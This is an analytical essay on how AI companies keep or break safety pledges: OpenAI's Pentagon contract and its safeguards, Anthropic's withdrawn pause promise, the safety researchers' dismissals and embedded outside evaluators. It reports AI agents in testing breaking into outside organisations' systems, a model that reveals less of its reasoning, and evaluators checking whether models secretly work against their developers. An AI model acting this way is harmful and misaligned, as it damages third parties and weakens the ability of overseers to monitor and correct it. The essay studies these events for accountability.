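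The campaign continued after May. In June two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documents, press reports and insiders' accounts about the company's leadership and safety culture (Fortune, 2025). It appeared too late to have caused the reversal but could have influenced the final terms. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The most important, in the campaigners' view, is that directors of the new corporation must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The campaigners still thought the restructuring was contrary to the mission, but they considered it a substantial improvement on the first plan.

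Comparing the 20 concessions with what campaigners had asked for would show how far their requests were met, but not who secured the concessions. Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI during the same months. The attorneys general's internal papers might show who was responsible, if they ever become public.

### The four disputes compared

| Dispute | What OpenAI had promised | Who objected | What they could threaten | Result |
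|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | Control by a nonprofit board | Nearly all staff, and investors, who opposed the board's decision | A joint move to Microsoft | The board reinstated him and three directors left |
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Nothing in public, but staff regarded vested shares as theirs | Current and former staff | Bad publicity, harder recruiting, possibly lawsuits | OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week |
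| Computing power, 2023–2024 | 20% of what it had secured by July 2023 | A safety team of about 25 people | Resignation and public criticism | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| Restructuring, 2024–2025 | Control by a nonprofit | Former staff, civil society, Musk, two attorneys general | Court action by the attorneys general, bad publicity | The nonprofit kept control on negotiated terms |

OpenAI gave way when nearly all its staff threatened to leave, when the concession was small, and when officials had legal power over its plans. It did not give way to a small team asking for a large concession. This fits the theory that a company weighs the expected punishment against what it gains by breaking a pledge. But the number of people involved, the size of the concession and the role of the law all varied between disputes, so four cases are too few to show which mattered most.

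The four cases are also not independent of one another. The 2023 revolt replaced directors and sidelined Sutskever, the exit agreements discouraged safety researchers from talking, and people who left over safety later joined the campaign about the nonprofit. All four cases became public, so the table leaves out any promise that managers quietly kept or broke. Only the computing promise was a specific pledge about safety research, so how quickly OpenAI dropped its exit terms is weak evidence of how it would respond to staff who wanted such a pledge kept.

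### A larger and richer workforce

OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 3,000 by mid-2025, so about three-quarters or more of its staff were new. Many of them joined a company already famous for ChatGPT rather than a research laboratory run by a nonprofit, and they may have expected different things from it. Nobody has published a survey comparing their views with those of earlier staff. The departures of safety researchers are better evidence that the audience for OpenAI's pledges changed, because those researchers said why they were leaving.

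Employees' shares also became far more valuable. The amounts they sold give some idea of the change, according to Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026).

| Share sale | Total sold by current and former staff | Valuation of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

In the October 2025 share sale, more than 600 people sold an average of nearly $11 million each. About 75 reached the $30 million limit, which OpenAI had raised from $10 million at investors' request, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. By November 2026, investors reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

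Employees with larger shareholdings lose more money when the company keeps a costly pledge. Suppose that keeping a pledge would lower OpenAI's value by 2%. An employee with $100,000 in shares would lose $2,000, while one with $10 million would lose $200,000. The second employee has a much stronger reason to hope that the company finds an excuse not to keep the pledge, even if both care about it equally.

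But people who have already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign. Kokotajlo risked far more relative to his means when he left in April 2024. He refused to sign the exit agreement although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares, but he could not have known when he refused that he would keep his.

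The two effects probably fall on different people. Only employees who had held their shares for at least two years could sell in October 2025, so the money went to longer-serving employees. Newer employees still had most of their wealth tied to OpenAI's success, and because the shares don't trade publicly, they could usually sell only when the company arranged it. By the time OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract in 2026, the employees with the most freedom to object were a shrinking proportion of the staff.

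## OpenAI's Pentagon contract of 2026: staff, customers and public opinion

OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. Three days later it announced tighter terms on surveillance, very probably because staff, customers and lawyers had objected. It is much less clear that the new terms restrict the Pentagon, or that customers kept up the pressure for more than a few days.

### Anthropic's refusal

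In a January 2026 memo, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to put language allowing any lawful use into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Tillipman, 2026). In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, reads this as covering technical limits inside a model as well as limits in a contract.

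The new policy clashed with Anthropic's existing work. The Pentagon had given the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was the first leading AI model on the military's classified networks. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and strike targets without human oversight. It said its Pentagon contracts had never included either use.

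Defence officials told Axios that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into service. They objected to a private company deciding how the military could use AI, and they worried that Anthropic might raise questions at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied. If the officials meant what they said, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who had the final say.

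On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could have cancelled its contract with Anthropic and bought from someone else. Anthropic was willing to end the contract and help with the transition, according to Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that a federal court in California set aside one of the two resulting designations in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one in September. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

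### From the joint letter to the revised contract

On 26 February, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter against supplying AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. It asked the leaders of both companies to refuse together. A company that refuses alone risks losing the contract to a rival, and the signatories thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

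Most of the signatories worked at Google. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, on the less established site WrittenlyHub, gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. TechRadar eventually put the total at almost a thousand. If 93 is about right, roughly 3% of OpenAI's staff signed, based on its 3,000 employees in mid-2025. By comparison, 97% of the staff signed a letter in November 2023 that threatened much more.

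That Thursday evening, Altman wrote in a memo to his staff that OpenAI had long opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. He also wrote that he was seeking a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. He would ask for a contract covering all uses except those that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". Employees who read the memo closely could have seen that he was proposing to enforce the limits differently from Anthropic.

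On Friday afternoon, just after Trump's order, Altman told a staff meeting that an agreement was emerging. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, citing a summary of the meeting, that the government would let OpenAI build its own safeguards and would not force a model to do a task it refused. Altman announced the deal a few hours later, so employees who first heard about it at the meeting had little time to object.

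Some OpenAI employees objected publicly over the following days. Leo Gao, who works on aligning AI systems with human intentions, accused the company of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing", according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think the deal was "worth it". Critics outside the company began a campaign to persuade ChatGPT users to switch to Claude, which became the most popular iPhone app in the United States on Saturday.

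Altman answered questions on X that night and admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed". On Monday 2 March he published a memo announcing new surveillance terms. He wrote that he had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the industry, but that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over how the company had reached the deal. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*. She also said she had deep respect for Altman. Her departure embarrassed OpenAI, but she did not run ChatGPT or the research behind it, and no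 group of colleagues is known to have followed her.

### What the revision changed

OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), first on 28 February and then with the additions of 2 March.

| Subject | First published terms | Additions of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable laws |
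| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans with it |
| Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Subject to surveillance law and Pentagon directives | The Pentagon "affirmed" that they would not use OpenAI's services |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | None |
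| Other high-stakes decisions | AI may not take decisions that the same authorities reserve for people | None |

The clause on purchased data is the clearest improvement. Companies sell phone location records and fitness app data, and Fortune (2026) describes experts' concern that AI can combine such data into a full picture of anyone's life. The law on this is unclear. Over the weekend Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, had written that the company "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". That is still true, but under the new clause the agency would break the contract if it deliberately used OpenAI's models to track Americans with the data.

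The exclusion of the NSA is harder to assess, because OpenAI published no clause containing it and says instead that the Pentagon affirmed it. Accounts also differ on how the NSA could gain access later. OpenAI's statement refers to a new agreement, while Altman's post, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), refers to "a follow-on modification" to the existing one, which sounds easier to arrange.

Altman told staff that AI should not be used for autonomous lethal weapons, but the contract's published weapons clause applies only where a law or policy already requires human control. In July OpenAI repeated the broader promise, saying that its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unless an unpublished clause goes further,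 that promise covers more than the contract does.

### Whether the new terms bind the Pentagon

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the revision "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did not address the concerns about weapons. He had already questioned OpenAI's claim that the contract would protect against later changes in law or policy. To him, the first terms seemed to hold the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law, but not to its current policy on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can change at any time.

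Tillipman is more doubtful about the surveillance terms. Anthropic had reportedly sought outright prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's terms instead refer to existing laws, which the Pentagon interprets first. OpenAI and the Pentagon may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional limit on searches) requires, but if the government later adopts a looser reading, it will probably apply that reading to the contract too.

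The word "intentionally" creates another problem. If an analyst asks a model to map the contacts of a suspect abroad, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 30 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it was investigating the suspect and that the profiles were incidental. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that the government has for years defended the mass collection of Americans' communications in much the same way.

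Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026) that the Pentagon might not count compiling dossiers on citizens as "surveillance". He also doubted that the contract excluded the NSA. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so both have reasons to be unsympathetic to OpenAI. But Tillipman and EFF also criticise the wording, and OpenAI could have answered the doubt about the NSA by publishing the relevant clause.

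OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman replies that by then the Pentagon would already have used the model as it wanted. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim compensation later. Many AI deals seem to use a more flexible type of agreement in which suppliers have only the rights they negotiated, and OpenAI has not said which type it signed. A supplier may also be unable to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

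The revised terms probably create a contractual duty, but the Pentagon largely gets to define it, and OpenAI would struggle to enforce it in time.

### OpenAI's case for technical safeguards

OpenAI says its critics pay too much attention to contract language. Its models will run only in the cloud, where the company can operate and update software that checks requests and blocks those that cross its limits. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also be involved. Mulligan argued that usage policies alone guarantee nothing, and said Anthropic depended on them because it had already supplied the military with models with fewer safeguards. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since any supplier would have to rely to some extent on the Pentagon's interpretation.

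This argument is serious because the safeguards can block a request without anyone having to sue, and Tillipman thinks they may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. Keeping the models in the cloud also makes it much harder to run one aboard a drone. But a model in the cloud can still help choose targets for people or other machines to strike, as Claude reportedly did in the war with Iran. Software that checks requests would probably also miss some surveillance, because a request to combine location records can look the same whether the people in them are Americans or foreigners.

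A larger problem is that the safeguards depend on the Pentagon's willingness to tolerate them. Tillipman asks what happens if they block a lawful use that the contract allows. Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would want the block removed. Altman told employees on 3 March that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

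The September appeals ruling adds to this risk. The court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude under the supply-chain law by training it not to perform certain tasks, regardless of the company's motive. Other suppliers whose models refuse lawful military requests could therefore face the same label as Anthropic. OpenAI is safer for now because the Pentagon agreed to its safeguards, but if they later disagree over those safeguards, the court has already held that the law covers this kind of conduct.

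### Why OpenAI reopened the contract

Tillipman attributes the revision to public backlash, including the staff letter and the boycott, rather than to any formal legal review. OpenAI says it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. The timing supports Tillipman's account, because a company seldom reopens a contract on the first working day after signing it unless something has gone wrong. Altman's apology also suggests that he had misjudged the reaction.

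It is harder to tell which audience mattered, because employees, customers and lawyers all complained over the same weekend. The revision dealt with purchased data, which lawyers and journalists had raised in detail, but did nothing about weapons, which the staff letter and Kalinowski treated as equally important. One plausible explanation is that the legal critics influenced what OpenAI asked for, while staff and customers made the request urgent. The Pentagon may also have found surveillance terms easier to accept than weapons terms.

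The Pentagon's position probably helped OpenAI get the additions. The Pentagon had just ordered the removal of Claude, and Axios reported that officials did not see xAI's Grok as a full replacement, so OpenAI had unusual leverage for a few days. The Pentagon could also agree to the additions without admitting a concession, since it maintained that it had never planned to use AI for domestic surveillance.

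As with the exit agreements in 2024, a sudden public reaction was enough to win a concession that required little sacrifice from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that OpenAI considered cancelling the Pentagon contract, and Google later signed its own any-lawful-use agreement despite staff objections.

### How long customers kept up the pressure

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, published the most detailed figures in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On Saturday 28 February, Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones almost four times as often as on Friday, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. The table shows changes from the previous day in the United States.

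| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's in-app revenue also rose, by 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday. These increases support the theory's prediction that a company can gain from keeping a pledge when a rival appears to abandon it.

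The damage to ChatGPT looks smaller over a longer period. Downloads had risen on Friday, so Sunday's were only about 6% below Thursday's. Daily users were down 2% from the previous week, although website visits were down 17%. Some people may use ChatGPT less at weekends. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times larger than Claude's, so a small share of its users could account for a large increase in Claude's.

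Protest does not explain all of Claude's rise in Apple's App Store either. Claude ranked 124th on 28 January and had made most of its climb by 22 February, before the crisis. Anthropic had also recently released a feature for importing memory, which Lee mentions as a possible sign of people switching for good.

ChatGPT uninstalls rose another 8% on 3 March, the day after OpenAI announced the new terms, so the revision did not immediately calm everyone. Lee's figures, which end that day, show that the reaction lasted at least four days, but not how many people had reinstalled ChatGPT a week later. A later count of ChatGPT's weekly users would not show this either, because growth in other countries could hide a lasting loss of Americans who cared about the contract.

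Investors, at least, do not seem to have expected lasting harm, since OpenAI's valuation kept rising during 2026. In terms of the simple model, customers were very likely to act for a few days, but the cost they imposed was probably modest. If the anger then faded, this fits Downs's attention cycle, but it also fits the simpler explanation that some customers stopped protesting because they thought the revision had solved the problem.

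### Whether anyone checked

OpenAI employees and independent analysts asked for outside lawyers to read the whole contract and report to concerned staff. No such review has become public. Mulligan first promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms, then told a critic that she was not obliged to share contract language. OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the full contract because the contract covers a classified system. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only publication could settle the matter.

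Six months later, journalists provided the closest thing to an outside check. The Intercept obtained contract papers by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, and Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the military had wanted a system with "minimal refusal rates". Such a system would have undercut the safeguards on which OpenAI bases its defence.

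OpenAI said the document was an early Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the wording, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. The Pentagon said that no active contract contains the phrase, although one of its lawyers had confirmed the document and then withdrawn the confirmation. If OpenAI's account is right, the draft is modest evidence that the company defended its safeguards in private. But The Intercept had asked for completed agreements and apparently received a draft, and the government had blacked out large parts of the later agreement covering classified networks. After a lawsuit and half a year, outsiders still could not read the full terms or see how the military was using the models.

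Employees can see more, but speaking up may have become riskier for them. Later in 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The three wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right about why it dismissed them, a researcher who learns that the Pentagon has breached a classified contract would have to consider the risk of being accused of mishandling information and dismissed.

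### Holding an opinion and acting on it

The same CBS report cites an AP-NORC poll in which almost two-thirds of Americans said AI was developing too quickly, so the potential audience for safety pledges is very large. But the question was about the pace of AI in general. Someone can give that answer without having heard of the Pentagon contract, distrusting OpenAI more than its rivals, or caring enough to change their vote.

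Suppose 65 people in a group of 100 think AI is moving too fast. Of those 65, 20 hear about the contract, eight dislike it and use ChatGPT, and two delete the app, only one of whom was paying for it. OpenAI then loses one paying customer, although most of the group shares the worry. These numbers are invented and the real proportions are unknown, but fewer people remain at each step from opinion to action, and a poll about the pace of AI measures only opinion.

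The most striking figures from the weekend's protests, such as the 775% rise in bad reviews, measure the easiest form of protest. Someone can write a one-star review in a minute and keep using ChatGPT. Deleting the app is a form of exit, but OpenAI loses no subscription fee when a free user does it. The company does lose money when someone cancels a subscription.

Voters could have more influence through Congress than through an app store. Under any-lawful-use terms, a new law against bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans would automatically narrow what the Pentagon may do with every supplier's models, including models from companies that never made a pledge. Tillipman thinks such questions belong with Congress and the courts, and OpenAI said in July that it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Legislators would have more reason to act if surveys showed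 that voters rank the subject above other issues, but a question about the pace of AI doesn't measure that.

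## Anthropic's pause promise and the outside-evaluator promises of 2026

The people who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract knew little about how OpenAI trains and tests its models. AI safety researchers know much more, and many of them work at AI companies or evaluate the companies' models from outside. They paid closer attention than any other group to Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, and to the promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

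### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the promise to pause did not depend on competitors. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

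If Anthropic needed six months to make a dangerous model secure and a rival had a model almost as capable, version 1 would have required Anthropic to pause for those six months, while version 3 would allow it to continue. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, so the new condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time. Version 3 relies more on disclosure, through roadmaps of planned safety work and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of Anthropic's models.

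Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors pressed ahead. The argument is serious because if the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones may build the most capable systems. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise. It also withdrew the promise at about the time when, by its own forecast, keeping it was likely to become difficult. Anthropic is not known to have paused any training under the old rule.

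Outside researchers noticed the change at once, but not all of them condemned it. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told TIME that the change was understandable. He also took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models, and he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. METR had strong reason to object because it first proposed such policies, but it also reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

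No large group of Anthropic employees is known to have resigned or signed a letter over the change. Some staff may have agreed with Kaplan and others objected privately. Customers did not punish the company either. Claude reached the top of the App Store four days after the new policy took effect, during the dispute over military use. Many people who switched to Claude to reward Anthropic for keeping its word probably had not heard that it had just withdrawn another promise.

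### Training pauses without a pledge

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, including the software company Hugging Face. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies then reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

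OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of this training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

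That condition closely resembles the promise Anthropic had withdrawn in February, but no such pledge required either company to stop. Anthropic did not use its pause pledge in the more than two years it was in force, then paused within months of withdrawing it, apparently because of the incidents.

An incident might be more effective than a pledge for several reasons. A company whose agents attack other businesses risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, so continuing to train becomes less attractive even if nobody accuses it of breaking a promise. A pledge also leaves room for managers to doubt that their safeguards are inadequate, and the break-ins removed that doubt. Public attention rose at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the response came from fear of criticism and how much from engineers wanting to fix an obvious fault.

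The pauses were also much shorter than the old pledge might have required. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, while a company that promised to wait for adequate safeguards might have to wait for a year. Each company also chose what to stop and when to start again. A clear pledge would have let outsiders ask whether the safeguards met a published standard before training resumed, but without one they mostly had to accept the company's word that it was ready.

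### From a staff letter to a promise of access

In late July about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that Washenko (2026) describes in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. The letter called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

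By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the letter, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. That was about 13% of OpenAI's mid-2025 staff, though the company had probably grown since, and around four times the number reported to have signed the February letter on military AI. Signing was less confrontational this time because the letter asked for action across the industry and didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking its word.

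Attention kept growing as METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published a report on the Hugging Face break-in at the end of August and, days later, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a widely shared warning that AI might wipe out humanity. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors who work inside a company), and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

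Anthropic said its evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Altman promised "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The phrase is imprecise, because an employee in sales can see much less than one who trains models. METR later gave a more useful definition, saying evaluators should ideally have the same access as an employee who studies similar questions, including access to the code.

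Either version would have been a large change from earlier practice. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved what outside assessors published. Its sample contracts treated results from unreleased models as confidential. Anthropic had similar powers over METR as late as August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, although it removed nothing.

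The Hugging Face investigation showed why better access would matter. The researchers first had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

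### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October were well placed to judge whether it was keeping Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the word "pacing", which the July letter used.

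The dispute followed a leak reported on 1 September by the news site The Information, which claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. All three researchers had been pressing OpenAI to keep that reasoning visible. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected them of passing secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI dismissed them a week later.

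OpenAI said that the three fired employees had broken rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal for this work, but that this was not the only reason they were fired.

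The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He calls the stated reasons a pretext, and says he had permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

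OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she needed the access for recruiting, later asked IT to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes when she opened a sensitive message. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute with what either side has published. Any company would investigate a leak of its model designs, whatever the suspects thought about safety, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but Korbak calls them a basic security practice. The lack of a written explanation is harder to defend, because OpenAI could have told the three which rules they had broken without telling the public. The three say it never did.

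In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues urged the company not to use the dismissals as an excuse to limit METR's work or abandon Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to embedding outside assessors, according to CBS News.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, about five weeks after Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the designs of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without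 revealing the redacted content.

These terms were much better than those METR had accepted for its review of the August Risk Report. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The coverage may have helped, but the deal must have been nearly complete by then.

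METR's terms are the best that Anthropic gives any evaluator. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company while doing other significant business with it. A reader who sees only the words "independent evaluator" can't tell which terms apply.

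METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first test of the agreement, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

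Readers therefore know that something important is missing, which they might never have learned under the old terms, but they still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Cotra had warned in September that this is a poor basis for safety standards, because the science is so young that experts can disagree about the same evidence. The assessment's account of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work alarmed people in the field, and some called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

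### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI had set out its own view of the assessors' role ten days after Altman's promise. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI listed four areas for them to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them. Security experts often give a company time to repair a flaw before describing it in public, so the request is normal, but it means the public is the last to hear about the worst problems.

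In the week Balesni left, outside assessors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access, according to his account in a November post by Mowshowitz. He says he asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed when Altman had already promised the access in public, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Apollo Research would look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. METR would examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce would check the quality of the company's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, would monitor training and help correct faults.

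| | An employee studying the same question | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | As long as the job lasts | Access under way by mid-October, first report on 5 November | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Scope | Code, systems and records relevant to the work | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with some subjects excluded | A narrow subject for each organisation |
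| Internal messaging | Ordinary use of Slack, the company's messaging tool | Internal tools and systems | No access to Slack |
| Talking to staff | Free to approach colleagues | Anthropic tells staff to share information outside protected categories | Mostly people whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publishing | Needs the company's permission | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Redaction of confidential information, and for Transluce nothing on internal-only models |

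OpenAI's programme falls short of the promise in the first four rows. The three dismissed researchers understood Altman to have promised ongoing access, but OpenAI agreed to pilots. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

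The scope was narrower than METR had wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This gap matters most for enforcing other pledges, because an assessor could examine a model thoroughly without learning whether managers had skipped a test they had promised to run.

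Messages between staff might reveal such a lapse. For example, an engineer might tell a colleague on Slack that a monitoring system had been switched off over the weekend, even if no official document recorded it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read internal Slack and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees.

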